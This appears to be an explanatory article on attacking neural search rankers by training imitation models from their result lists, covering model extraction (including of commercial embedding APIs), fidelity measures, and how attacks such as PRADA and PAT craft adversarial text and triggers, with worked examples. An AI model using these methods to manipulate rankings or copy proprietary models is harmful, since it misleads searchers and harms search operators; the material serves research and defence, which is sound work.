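# Attacking search rankers through imitation models, and how well the attacks transfer

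## What does it mean to attack a ranker through a copy of it?

Ranking models set the order in which a search engine, online shop or question-answering system presents documents for a query. A high rank brings readers and buyers, so site owners have long tried to manipulate rankings with tricks such as stuffing pages with popular search words or building networks of links. A newer method is the imitation attack. The attacker trains a private model to reproduce the search engine's rankings, edits a document until the private model ranks it highly, and then publishes it, hoping the search engine will rank it highly too.

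A seller of hiking boots has a product page at rank 80 for the query "waterproof boots" and wants it in the top ten. The seller can type in any query and see the order of the results, but gets no scores and knows nothing about the model behind them. The seller could change a sentence, wait for the engine to index the page again, check the rank and repeat, but this is slow, and a long run of odd edits to one page may draw attention. Alternatively, the seller could collect result lists for many queries, train a copy of the ranker on them, and try thousands of edits on the copy. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of attacks on machine-learning systems, includes nearly the same case, in which a marketplace seller watches which images a platform picks for its catalogue, reconstructs the ranking model from those choices, and designs images that rank higher.

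Researchers call the system under attack the victim and the attacker's own model the surrogate, or substitute. Imitation means training the surrogate on the victim's result lists, and fidelity is how closely the two models' rankings agree. An adversarial document is one edited so that a ranker places it higher than its content deserves. Transfer is the success of such a document against a model other than the one the attacker optimised it on.

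### The search pipeline

Many search systems work in two stages. A fast method picks hundreds or thousands of candidates from millions of documents, and then a slower, more accurate model, the reranker, puts them in their final order. The classic first stage is BM25, a formula that scores a document by the query words it contains. BM25 misses synonyms, but production systems still use it widely because it needs little computation, as *Order-Disorder* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) points out.

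The usual reranker is a cross-encoder. It joins the query and one document into a single text, runs that text through a language model such as Google's BERT, and produces one relevance score. The score is accurate because every word of the query can influence how the model processes every word of the document. But processing them together also means the model must run again for each pair of query and document, so operators apply cross-encoders only to the candidates.

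Dense retrievers avoid this computation by turning queries and documents into vectors separately and returning the documents whose vectors are nearest to the query's. The operator can compute the document vectors in advance, so the retriever can search a whole collection and replace BM25 in the first stage. Some newer systems use a large language model as the reranker. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) attacks RankZephyr, an open model of this type, along with several others. RankZephyr orders 20 documents at a time, moving along the list in overlapping steps.

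The seller has to succeed at both stages, because an edit that raises the reranker's score is useless if the first stage leaves the page out. Experiments on rerankers mostly skip the first stage, since they start from documents that are already among the candidates.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with full access, or white-box access, knows the victim's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients. A gradient shows how much each small change to the input would raise or lower the score, so the attacker can use it to find the words that affect the score most. With score access, the attacker sees each document's relevance score but not the model's internals. With rank-only access, which papers call the decision-based black-box setting, the attacker sees only the order of the results.

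An attacker who sees only ranks may not be able to tell whether a small edit helped. Suppose the seller swaps one word and the page's hidden score rises from 5.10 to 5.14, while the page just above it has 5.30. The page stays at rank 80, so this useful edit looks the same as a useless one. If the seller could see the scores, they would know the swap helped and could build on it. A surrogate helps because the attacker can read its scores and gradients at will.

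*PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presented one of the first attacks of this kind on text rankers. It treated rank-only access as the realistic case because most real search engines are closed and return only an ordering. Before that, researchers had mainly studied attackers with full access, according to *RobustMask* (2025). The same reasoning for limited access is common in work on classifiers, which assign an input to one of several classes. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) describes label-only attacks as the most practical kind because deployed applications typically return only a label.

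The argument is sound for a public results page but weaker for services that companies sell to developers. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reviewed five machine-learning services, and all but one returned confidence scores along with their predictions. The argument is also weaker when the ranker is an open model. A small cross-encoder from the MiniLM family, a common victim in ranking experiments, can be downloaded for free, so an operator who runs it unchanged gives full access to any attacker who guesses which model it is.

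Even within the rank-only setting, papers differ in what else the attacker can see or do. Wu and colleagues let the attacker see 100 ranked documents per query, far more than an ordinary results page shows. Liu and colleagues allow for an attacker who has obtained a small part of the victim's training data. Bigdeli and colleagues let the attacker query the victim and edit one document before the engine indexes it, but not change the ranking model, the other documents or the queries that people type.

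### The goal, stated formally

Wu and colleagues write the attack as a search under a constraint. Given a query q and a document d, the attacker looks for an edit p such that

Rank(q, d + p) < Rank(q, d), while Sim(d, d + p) ≥ ε.

Rank is the position in the victim's list, so a smaller number is better. Sim is the similarity between the original and the edited document, and ε is the lowest similarity the attacker will accept. Wu and colleagues compute Sim by turning both texts into vectors with a sentence-encoding model and taking the cosine of the angle between them. Without the similarity condition the problem would be trivial, since the seller could replace the whole page with the text of the top result, but the page would then no longer sell the seller's boots.

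A small edit can raise a document's rank a lot. *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one inserted sentence moves a document from 88th place to 9th, which is almost exactly what the seller wants.

The similarity condition doesn't guarantee that readers will miss the edit, though. Wu and colleagues tested an old spam trick, which is to overwrite a stretch of a document with query words. The edited documents kept an average similarity of about 88 out of 100, but human annotators judged only 6% of the ones they were shown to be untouched, compared with 88% of the original documents. Bigdeli and colleagues therefore also require the attacker to leave the original wording alone and insert only text that is fluent and fits its surroundings.

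Bigdeli and colleagues also change the target. Any improvement in rank satisfies the inequality above, even a move from 80 to 79. They instead require Rank(q, d + p) ≤ k, and set k to 10 in their experiments. Reaching the top 10 matters more to a seller who wants customers than a small gain far down the list.

Neither version can be solved directly under rank-only access, because ranks move in whole steps and give the attacker no gradient to follow. The attacker instead uses a surrogate, in two phases. In the first, the attacker collects the victim's result lists and trains the surrogate to put documents in the same order. In the second, the attacker searches for an edit that the surrogate scores highly. If the attacker never consults the victim during the second phase, the attack works only if the edit transfers to the victim. In some attacks, the attacker also uses live feedback, submitting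 draft edits to the victim and keeping those that raise the rank.

### Where the scheme comes from

Both phases come from research on classifiers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, and that a second network with different training often misclassifies the same altered image. Such inputs are called adversarial examples.

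Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used the finding to attack systems whose insides are hidden. They sent a victim classifier inputs they had made, recorded only the label it returned for each, trained a substitute on those labels, and crafted adversarial examples on the substitute. A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of these examples. The substitute had to place the boundaries between classes roughly where the victim did, but it did not have to be especially accurate. They also found that the gradients of the two models were correlated, which helps to explain why an edit that works on one tends to work on the other.

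How well adversarial examples transfer depends heavily on the pair of models. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) crafted adversarial examples on several types of classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits, then tried them on the others. A decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of them, depending on the type of model they came from. For a deep neural network, the range was 0.82% to 38.27%. Transfer was common, but close to nil from some types of model to others. It is an open question whether transfer between rankers with different designs is also uneven.

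There is another reason to be careful when applying results from classifiers to rankers. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports that examples designed to cause any error transfer easily, but those designed to produce a particular wrong label rarely produce that label in another model. The boot seller's aim is closer to the second case, because one particular page has to rise for one query. But any rise counts, which makes the target much broader than one label out of a thousand. The classifier results therefore make transfer between rankers plausible, but they don't show how strong it will be.

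The copying phase is also studied separately, under the name model extraction. Tramèr and colleagues showed that a model can be copied with very few queries if the service returns precise confidence values. A logistic regression with d input features has d + 1 unknown parameters, and each query with its confidence value yields one equation, so about d + 1 random queries are enough to solve for all of them. Extraction still worked when the service returned only labels, with copies that matched several types of model on more than 99% of inputs, but it took up to 100 times as many queries. Tramèr and colleagues also listed evasion among the motives, since an attacker can use a copied spam or fraud filter to practice getting past the real one.

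A ranked list gives an attacker more information than a label. A list of 100 documents contains 4,950 pairs, and it shows which document in each pair the victim placed higher. Researchers exploited this first in image search and recommendation. In *QAIR*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) copied an image-search model with 1,111 queries, using images from each round of results as the queries for the next. Their attacker altered the query image to spoil the results rather than to promote an item in the list. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021) targeted systems that suggest a user's next purchase or film. It built a surrogate from top-k lists without any of the original training data, prepared attacks on the surrogate, and transferred them to the victim. *LLM4MEA* (2025) assumes a recommender that returns its top k items in order but withholds the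 probabilities, which is rank-only access.

The first attacks of this kind on text rankers appeared in 2022. PRADA, from April, substitutes synonyms for the words in a document that most affect the surrogate's ranking. Order-Disorder followed in September with a method called PAT, which puts a trigger of about six words in front of the passage. Order-Disorder distinguishes its imitation step from ordinary distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one's scores, because a closed search engine doesn't reveal its scores.

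PRADA uses the surrogate to choose its words, but then submits each replacement to the victim and keeps it only if the rank improves. Its success figures therefore reflect both the quality of the copy and the benefit of live feedback. PAT's triggers go to the victim without such a check, so they are a purer test of transfer. Both attacks date from a period when the victims were BERT-style rerankers, and by 2026 Bigdeli and colleagues were using them as baselines for newer attacks.

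### How researchers count success

Papers on these attacks often report three measures. The success rate is the share of attacked documents that rise in the ranking. Wu and colleagues compute it for each query and then average over queries, counting a rise of even one place as a success. The top-10 rate is the share of attacked documents that reach the first ten results, and many papers also give a top-50 rate. The average rank gain, or boost, is the mean number of places gained, with falls counted as negative.

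One attack can do better than another on some of these figures and worse on others. For example, 100 pages might each start at rank 80 for their own query. Attack A lifts 94 of them by three places, takes one to rank 8 and leaves five where they were. Attack B takes 40 pages to rank 10 and pushes the other 60 down ten places.

| Invented example | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 40% |
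| Top-10 rate | 1% | 40% |
| Average rank gain | 3.5 places | 22 places |

By success rate A is far ahead, and it is nearly useless. Any seller would choose B and accept the risk.

Something close to attack A occurs in real results. When Bigdeli and colleagues re-tested PAT on documents from the very bottom of the list, 80.1% of them rose but only 0.1% reached the top ten. The average gain can also make an attack look more effective than it is, because a page that climbs from rank 998 to rank 250 still gains no readers. On the same documents, another trigger method, Brittle-BERT, produced an average gain of 744.5 places, but only 4.2% of the documents reached the top ten.

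Most of the experiments use MS MARCO, a collection built from real queries to Microsoft's search engine Bing. The passage version has about 8.8 million short texts, averaging 58 words, and 6,980 development queries that researchers usually test on. A separate version has 3.2 million full web documents of about 1,100 words. Most queries have only one passage marked as relevant, so a document picked from far down a list is very unlikely to be labeled relevant.

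Researchers now commonly attack two sets of documents for each query. Easy-5 is five documents from ranks 51 to 100, one picked at random from each block of ten. Hard-5 is the bottom five of about 1,000 candidates. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 queries, so each set had 5,000 target documents. The 2022 papers had used similar sets. Wu and colleagues picked one document from every block of ten between ranks 11 and 100, and Liu and colleagues attacked the bottom five.

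The boot seller's page, at rank 80, is an Easy-5 case. Hard-5 is the tougher test of whether a ranker can go badly wrong, because its documents usually have nothing to do with the query. It is also further from what an outsider could observe, because search engines cut off their lists long before rank 1,000. Average gains on the two sets are not comparable, since an Easy-5 document can rise at most 99 places, while a Hard-5 document can rise more than 990.

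That ceiling holds only for the ranker that supplied the starting positions. Bigdeli and colleagues chose their documents from one victim's ranking and then tried the edited versions on other rankers, where the same documents can start much lower, so some of their average gains on Easy-5 exceed 100 places. Top-10 rates from different sets of queries are also not directly comparable. The team also tested on 200 queries from the 2019 edition of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Their own attack, CRAFT, brought 79.5% of Easy-5 documents into the top ten on those queries, compared with 44.5% on MS MARCO with the same victim.

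## How can a ranker be copied from its result lists?

If the search engine puts one page third and another ninth for "waterproof boots", a good copy should also score the third-placed page higher. A few thousand lists contain millions of these comparisons. An attacker can train a model such as BERT on them, much as a search company would train one on human judgements of relevance.

### From lists to training pairs

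The attacker starts with a set of queries, which don't need relevance labels because the victim's ordering serves as the labels. Wu and colleagues used the test queries of MS MARCO, Liu and colleagues used its development queries for Order-Disorder, and Chen and colleagues used up to 6,837 queries from a separate evaluation set. For each query, the attacker saves the order of the results and the text of the documents, since the surrogate takes that text as input.

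The attack was easier in these experiments than it would be in practice, because the victim rankers were trained on the same kind of queries the attacker used. The boot seller would have to think up queries or find a list of popular searches.

The attacker then turns each list into triples, each made up of a query, a higher-ranked document and a lower-ranked one. A list of n results contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Chen and colleagues used the top 29 results, which gives 406 pairs per query, so 200 queries give 81,200 triples and 6,837 queries give about 2.78 million. A page of ten results contains only 45 pairs, so 6,837 queries would give about 308,000 triples.

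A pair shows which document the victim ranked higher, but not how far apart their scores were. The victim may have scored the first two results almost equally and the 29th far lower, but the pairs (1, 2) and (1, 29) look the same in the training data.

Wu and colleagues used fewer pairs. They borrowed from pseudo-relevance feedback, an old search technique that assumes the top results are relevant. PRADA treats the first result in a list of 100 as relevant and the other 99 as irrelevant, which gives 99 pairs per query but discards the order of everything below first place. This suits MS MARCO, where most queries have only one relevant passage. Order-Disorder keeps the order within the top of the list, as do Chen and colleagues, so their surrogates also learn how the victim ranks good results against each other.

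### Two ways to learn from a pair

PRADA trains its surrogate with a hinge loss. For the top result d₁ and any other result d′, the loss is

L = max(0, β − s(q, d₁) + s(q, d′)),

where s is the surrogate's score and β is a margin, usually 1. The loss is zero once the top result leads by at least the margin.

Suppose the surrogate gives the top result a score of 2.0 and another result 1.4. The order is right, but the gap is less than 1, so the pair's loss is max(0, 1 − 2.0 + 1.4) = 0.4. A result scoring 0.5 adds no loss. A result scoring 2.3, which the surrogate wrongly ranks first, adds 1.3. The average loss over the three pairs is 0.57, and training adjusts the surrogate's parameters to reduce it.

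Chen and colleagues applied the same loss, with the same margin, to all 406 pairs. To satisfy every pair, the surrogate would have to score the first document at least 28 points above the 29th, whatever the gap between the victim's scores. The surrogate can therefore match the victim's order, but the size of its scores can't be used to infer the victim's scores.

Liu and colleagues used a softmax loss instead. Their surrogate, which they call Pairwise BERT, reads the query with each document in turn and produces two numbers per document. The loss for documents i and j is

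L = −y · log softmax(sᵢ − sⱼ),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the two-number scores and y marks which document the victim ranked higher. The softmax function turns the difference into two probabilities that add up to one.

For example, let sᵢ be (−0.5, 1.5) and sⱼ be (0.1, 1.1). The difference is (−0.6, 0.4), and the softmax gives document i a 73% chance of ranking higher. The loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the victim ranked document i higher, and about 1.31 if it ranked document j higher. Liu and colleagues also add each pair a second time with the documents swapped, so that both labels appear equally often in the surrogate's training data. After training, they use the second of a document's two numbers as its score.

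The hinge loss stops affecting a pair of documents once the gap between their scores is wide enough, while the softmax loss keeps pushing their scores apart, though more and more weakly.

### Measuring how close the copy is

Researchers mostly report two measures of fidelity. The first is the overlap of the top ten, which papers call Inter@10:

Inter@10 = (number of documents in both top tens) / 10.

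If the victim and the copy share seven documents, the overlap is 70%, whatever order the seven are in. The second measure, rank-biased overlap or RBO, takes order into account and gives most weight to the top of the list:

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × A(d), summed over d = 1, 2, 3, ...

A(d) is the share of the top d documents that the two lists have in common. p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the top of the lists. Liu et al. and Chen et al. both set p to 0.7, which gives depth 1 a weight of 0.3, depth 2 a weight of 0.21, and the first three depths together about 66% of the total weight.

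Suppose a copy returns the victim's results with the first two swapped. The lists have nothing in common at depth 1 and agree fully at every other depth, so the RBO is 1 − 0.3 = 70%. The same calculation for two other imaginary copies shows how much the measures can differ.

| Invented copy | Inter@10 | RBO (p = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps results 1 and 2 | 100% | 70% |
| Swaps results 9 and 10 | 100% | 99.8% |
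| Swaps results 6–10 with results 11–15 | 50% | 95% |

Some papers report ranking accuracy instead, often as MRR@10. Each query scores 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document, or zero if none is in the top ten, and MRR@10 is the average of these scores. It compares each model with human labels, not with the other model. Two rankers can be equally accurate and make different mistakes, so similar MRR values are only weak evidence of a close copy.

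### How close the copies of rerankers came

Liu and colleagues copied two rerankers, MiniLM and BERT-Large. They trained their surrogate, a BERT-Base model, first on Natural Questions, a public set of questions from Google searches with passages from Wikipedia, and then on about 2.7 million triples from the victim's lists. The copy of MiniLM shared 77.0% of the victim's top ten and had an RBO of 66.1%. The copy of BERT-Large shared 71.3% and had an RBO of 63.0%. The MiniLM copy looks even closer by MRR@10, with 38.3 against the victim's 39.7.

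The MiniLM copy's 77% overlap with its victim is about as high as the overlap between two models that differ only in their random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. Liu and colleagues report that two Pairwise BERT models with identical settings and different seeds shared only 75.3% of their top tens, with an RBO of 64.4%. Chance alone can therefore change about a quarter of the top ten, which suggests that overlap has a practical ceiling somewhere in the high 70s.

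A copy can match a model more closely than a twin does, though, because it learns that particular model's choices, mistakes included, while a twin only learns the same task. When Liu and colleagues trained a Pairwise BERT on the result lists of another Pairwise BERT, the overlap was 77.7%, hardly better than between twins, but the RBO was 84.7%, because the copy was much better than a twin at matching the first few places.

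It is also unclear what the 75.3% measures. The paper's results section presents it as a comparison of two seeds, but according to the experimental settings, the same table entry measures agreement with BERT-Large. If the settings are right, copying BERT-Large gained nothing on this measure, because a model trained only on MS MARCO's public labels agreed with BERT-Large more often than the copies trained on its lists did. There would also be no measured ceiling on agreement.

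Some of the overlap between a copy and its victim doesn't come from copying. The copy of BERT-Large was not trained on MiniLM's lists, yet it shared 68.4% of MiniLM's top-ten results. The copy of MiniLM shared 68.6% of BERT-Large's. Training on the victim's own lists instead of the other model's added 8.6 points of overlap for MiniLM and only 2.7 for BERT-Large. Good rankers tend to rank the same passages highly, and a copy that ranks well gets most of its overlap from this similarity.

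MiniLM was easier to copy than BERT-Large, even though BERT-Large is closer in design to the surrogate. Liu and colleagues conclude that the victim's ranking quality matters more than its architecture, but two victims are limited evidence for this.

### What helps: more queries, pre-training and the choice of pairs

The number of queries makes the biggest difference. Chen and colleagues trained two copies of the same MiniLM reranker, one on 6,837 queries and one on 200. They also trained a ranker on Natural Questions, without any of the victim's lists, and compared all three with the victim on the development queries.

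| Ranker | Inter@10 with MiniLM | RBO with MiniLM |
|---|---|---|
| Copy from 6,837 queries | 73.1% | 66.2% |
| Copy from 200 queries | 41.0% | 31.2% |
| Natural Questions only | 27.3% | 37.6% |
| BM25 | 22.8% | 31.5% |

The 200-query copy finds more of the victim's top ten than the Natural Questions ranker does, but it matches the victim less well at the very top of the list. By RBO it is no closer to the victim than BM25, which does not use the victim's lists at all. An attacker therefore has a poor copy with either 200 queries or none, and how much that matters depends on the attack.

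Chen and colleagues started the 200-query copy from plain BERT. They didn't try training it on public data first and then on the 200 lists, as a sensible attacker would. That would probably produce a better copy, because pre-training helped Liu and colleagues even when they had plenty of lists.

| Inter@10 with the victim | No pre-training | Natural Questions first | MS MARCO first |
|---|---|---|---|
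| Copy of MiniLM | 70.9% | 77.0% | 77.2% |
| Copy of BERT-Large | 66.1% | 71.3% | 72.1% |

A second table in the same paper lists the MiniLM copies without pre-training at 72% to 73%, so pre-training adds between four and six points for that victim. This makes sense because a plain BERT model has to learn both what relevance is and how this victim ranks it from the same lists, while a pre-trained model has already learned the first. The attacker doesn't need the victim's own training data for pre-training, since Natural Questions worked about as well as a sample of MS MARCO.

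The choice of loss seems to matter less. Without pre-training, Chen and colleagues reached 73.1% with the hinge loss, almost the same as Liu and colleagues with the softmax loss, though the two teams tested on different queries.

Liu and colleagues also varied which pairs they took from each list. They paired the top N results with each other and with some randomly chosen lower ones, keeping the total near 400 pairs per query. For example, the top 15 with 19 others gives 105 + 15 × 19 = 390 pairs. With Natural Questions pre-training, the overlap with MiniLM ranged from 74.0% to 77.0% across these mixes. They used the best mix, the top 25 with four others, for their final copies.

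With about 1,000 pairs per query, the RBO of these copies was lower, at 57.5% to 61.5%, compared with 60.4% to 66.1% before. Liu and colleagues suspect that the larger sets contain too many easy pairs, such as a good answer against an unrelated passage, and that the surrogate overfits to them. The evidence is thin because they measured fidelity on only 43 queries, or 430 places in all, so a difference of three percentage points is about 13 documents. For the copies without pre-training, the larger sets raised the top-ten overlap from about 72% or 73% to between 74% and 76%. An attacker still seems to gain little by collecting more than about 30 documents per query.

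### Copying a retriever hidden behind a reranker

In these experiments, the attacker saw the lists that the rerankers produced. A dense retriever in a two-stage pipeline is harder to copy because a reranker reorders its candidates before the attacker sees them. The only direct evidence about the retriever is which documents appear in the final list.

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to copy a pipeline's retriever when the attacker could see only the final ranking. They are a different group from the one behind Order-Disorder. The pipeline used coCondenser as the retriever and PROP as the reranker. The surrogate was also a dense retriever, built on BERT.

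For each query, the first result serves as the positive example. The rest of the list serves as hard negatives, which are documents on the right topic that the surrogate should still place below the positive one. Results from other queries serve as random negatives. The loss is

L = −log [ P / (P + H + R) ],

where P is the surrogate's relevance value for the positive document, H the value for the hard negatives and R the value for the random ones. If P is 6, H is 3 and R is 1, the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. Training raises P's share of the total. The group used both types of negative because dense retrievers generally need both to perform well.

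The hard negatives are a weak point because the real retriever returned all of them as candidates, and only the reranker placed them below first. Training the surrogate to push them away from the query probably teaches it to imitate the reranker to some extent, as well as the retriever. This makes the surrogate a less faithful copy of the retriever, though that may not matter to an attacker whose document has to get past both models.

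### Working with only ten results

The pipeline above returned 100 documents per query for one dataset and 1,000 for the other. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *SentAttack* that systems that feed search results to a language model typically return only five to ten documents. They assumed a list of ten and found a way to extend it.

The iterative retrieval module sends the query to the system and collects the ten results. It then submits each result as a new query and collects ten more documents. One training query thus takes 11 submissions and returns up to 100 further documents, depending on how many are duplicates. Positive examples come from the original ten results, hard negatives from the further documents, and random negatives from other queries. The loss has the same form as before.

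Besides making up for the short list, this gives better hard negatives. Many of the extra documents are close to the topic but missed the original top ten, so they show which near matches the pipeline ranks lower. The method requires 11 times as many submissions, and the system must accept a whole document as a query, which an ordinary search box may not do.

Wei and colleagues judged the copy by how well an attack worked with it. On the longer web documents, 35.2% of the attacked documents reached the top ten with the copy, compared with 38.8% with the real retriever. On the short passages, 32.7% reached the top 100 with the copy and 34.5% with the real retriever. The gaps are small, but this tests the copy's fidelity only indirectly. The attack also pastes in text from documents that the system retrieves for the query, and that step depends less on an accurate copy.

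### Keeping the copy up to date

Search engines add and drop pages and retrain their models, so a copy becomes outdated. In *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested an attacker who updates the copy each time the victim changes.

They simulated three kinds of change, each with four updates. In one, the collection started at 60% of its full size and grew by another 10% each time. In another, it lost 10% of its documents each time. In the third, the search engine treated any document that had climbed more than 20 places as suspicious and trained its ranker to push such documents down. After each update, the attacker collected new lists and trained the existing copy on them for one more pass, which takes much less computation than training a new copy.

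The copy used PRADA's hinge loss, with an adjustment to how many top results counted as relevant. For MS MARCO, only the first result did, which gives 99 pairs per query from a list of 100. For ClueWeb09, a web collection with many relevant pages per query, the top 20 counted, which gives 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs from a list of the same length. An outsider might not know which setting suits a given search engine.

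Before any updates, the copy's MRR@10 on MS MARCO was 35.40 and the victim's was 38.61. The copy was a decent ranker, but these scores don't measure how often the two agreed. The experiment also doesn't show how much the updates helped, because every attack that relied on a copy used an updated one.

### Copying a model that returns vectors

Some services return much more than a ranked list. Companies such as OpenAI and Cohere sell access to embedding models, which take a text from the customer and return a vector. If a search system uses one of these models as its dense retriever, an attacker can open an account and query the same model.

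Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, copied what were then the flagship embedding models of Cohere and OpenAI. They sent in queries and passages from MS MARCO, recorded the vectors, and trained BERT models to produce the same ones, so they didn't need result lists or pairs. The loss was the negative of the average cosine similarity between the original vector and the copy's vector for the same text. Cohere's vectors had 1,024 numbers and OpenAI's had 3,072, so an added layer expanded BERT's output to the right length where necessary.

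Their largest copies were trained on about 8.7 million texts. Fetching the vectors cost roughly $88 from OpenAI or $68 from Cohere, and renting a graphics processor for 268 hours cost about $198, so each of these copies cost less than $300 in total. The table gives retrieval accuracy as nDCG@10, which is higher when a ranker places relevant documents near the top of its first ten results. BEIR is a benchmark of search tasks from many other fields.

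| nDCG@10 | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere, MS MARCO test queries | 71.1 | 71.8 |
| Cohere, BEIR | 52.8 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI, MS MARCO test queries | 71.7 | 68.8 |
| OpenAI, BEIR | 52.5 | 46.7 |

The copies score close to the originals on the kind of text they trained on and fall five or six points behind elsewhere. In a more informative test of fidelity, Tamber and colleagues encoded the queries with the copy but kept the original model's document vectors. This works only if the copy places texts in nearly the same positions as the original. On BEIR, the Cohere copy scored 51.9 this way, less than a point below the original, and the OpenAI copy scored 47.4.

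Cohere's model also took less data to copy. A smaller copy trained on 100,000 of its vectors scored 67.5 on the MS MARCO test queries, while the equivalent OpenAI copy reached 64.9 with 400,000. Because Cohere's public tool for splitting text into tokens is of the BERT type, Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere built its model on a version of BERT, the same starting point as their copies. If they are right, a shared architecture helps the attacker, the opposite of what Order-Disorder found for rerankers. Each finding rests on only two victims, and a shared starting point may help more when the copy has to match exact vectors than when it only has to match an order.

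An attacker with this kind of access doesn't need a copy for some purposes. The seller could send the query and a draft of the boot page to the service and compute their similarity directly, which amounts to score access. A copy also provides gradients and saves the seller from paying for every draft.

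## How is the copy used to write a document that ranks higher?

The attacker trains the surrogate by adjusting it until it ranks a fixed set of documents much as the victim does. To write an adversarial document, the attacker then keeps the surrogate fixed and changes one document until the surrogate ranks it highly.

Text is hard to optimise because a word can't be changed slightly, the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. The surrogate represents each word as a vector, called its embedding, and the gradient shows which way to move that vector to raise the score, but the moved vector rarely matches a real word. The published attacks differ mainly in how they turn gradients and scores into readable text, and so in what they use the surrogate for.

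The attacks also differ in whether the attacker uses feedback from the victim model while writing. In a pure transfer attack, the attacker finishes the document using only the surrogate, and the victim model ranks it only after it is published.

### Gradients for choosing words

PRADA chooses its synonyms with the hinge loss that also trained its surrogate, now with the seller's page in the place of the top result:

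L = Σ max(0, β − s(q, d + p) + s(q, d′)), summed over every other document d′ in the list.

Here p is the edit, and the margin β is again 1. Suppose the page scores 1.0 and two competitors score 1.6 and 0.4. The loss is 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0. If an edit raises the page's score to 1.5, the loss falls to 1.1, all of which comes from the stronger competitor. The loss reaches zero only when the page leads every other document by at least one point, so PRADA optimizes for first place even though a rise of one place counts as a success.

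PRADA starts by finding the words that matter most. For each token (a word or a piece of one) with embedding eᵢ, it computes

Iᵢ = ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖²,

the squared length of the gradient. A large value means that a small change to this token would change the loss a lot. Wu and colleagues worked on the 50 most important tokens in a web document and the top 20 in a short passage.

Next, PRADA shifts the embeddings of those tokens in the direction that lowers the loss:

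d ← d − α · g / ‖g‖²,

where g is the gradient and α is the step size. It repeats the step three times with a fresh gradient. The result is a set of vectors that the surrogate would score more highly, but they don't correspond to any text.

To turn the shifted vectors back into text, PRADA looks up synonyms for each important word in a second embedding space, built so that only synonyms lie close together. It picks the synonym whose embedding in the surrogate is closest to the shifted vector, substitutes it into the document, and keeps the change only if the victim ranks the new version higher. Each word requires one check, so a single web document can take up to 50 checks.

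In one published example, the query is "government does do" and the page is about the government of Japan. PRADA changed "today" to "currently", "useful" to "helpful", and "it awards the vote" to "he awards the vote". The page rose from rank 60 to rank 35. Overwriting part of the same page with repeated query words raised it to rank 38, but made the text obvious spam.

Wu and colleagues also tested PRADA with parts removed, and the results give an idea of how much the surrogate and the victim's feedback each contribute.

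| Version of PRADA | Victim checks each swap? | Web documents that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Yes | 96.7% |
| Random choice of words | Yes | 86.1% |
| Random shift of the embeddings | Yes | 94.7% |
| Words nearest the shifted vectors, no synonym step | No | 39.6% |
| The same, with a random shift | No | 5.8% |

Replacing the surrogate's shift with a random one lowers the result by only two points when the attack uses feedback from the victim, but from 39.6% to 5.8% when it doesn't. Much of the complete method's performance seems to come from using feedback to reject the surrogate's bad suggestions. However, the versions without feedback also drop the restriction to synonyms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

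### A guide for writing a trigger

PAT, the attack in Order-Disorder, looks for a short trigger t to put in front of the passage. The trigger should minimise

L(q, t ⊕ p, A),

where L is the softmax loss from the surrogate's training, p is now the passage and ⊕ joins two texts. A is the anchor, made by running the top three results together. The loss falls as the surrogate becomes more confident that the passage with its trigger should rank above the anchor.

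PAT uses a language model to write the trigger from left to right, and the surrogate to guide the choice of words. At each position, the language model scores every word in its vocabulary as a possible next word. PAT first treats the next word as a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary. The weights can change by small amounts, so PAT can use the surrogate's gradient to shift weight towards words that lower the loss. PAT also gives a bonus to words that resemble the query or occur in the anchor.

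PAT then returns to real words. It takes the most heavily weighted candidates and scores each candidate w by

s(q, t + w) + λ₁ · log P(t + w) + λ₂ · f(p, t + w).

The first term is the surrogate's relevance score for the trigger so far with w added. The second is the log-probability of those words under the language model, which rewards fluent text. The third comes from a BERT model that estimates whether one text follows naturally from another, and it rewards triggers that fit the passage. The two λs set the weight of fluency and fit relative to the relevance score. PAT uses beam search, keeping the ten best partial triggers at every step, and returns the best complete trigger.

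The formula only approximates what the attacker wants. The surrogate scores the trigger alone, but the victim will score the trigger and passage together. The third term measures whether the trigger could follow the passage, but the attacker will put the trigger before the passage.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with the query "what type of eruption does pavolf have", probably a misspelling of Pavlof, a volcano in Alaska. The target passage is about the cost of the French and Indian War and the Stamp Act of 1765. The victim model, MiniLM, had ranked it 998th.

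| Version of PAT | Trigger | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | is known as torvolf | 65 |
| Without the fluency term | type known as torvolf | 6 |
| Without the fit term | this type occurs two convolf | 123 |
| Without either | this type known protovolf | 14 |

"Torvolf", "convolf" and "protovolf" are not real words. BERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces, and PAT can join pieces into new words. All three end in "volf", like the misspelled name in the query. A history passage thus climbs more than 900 places with four added words that give a reader no information about volcanoes.

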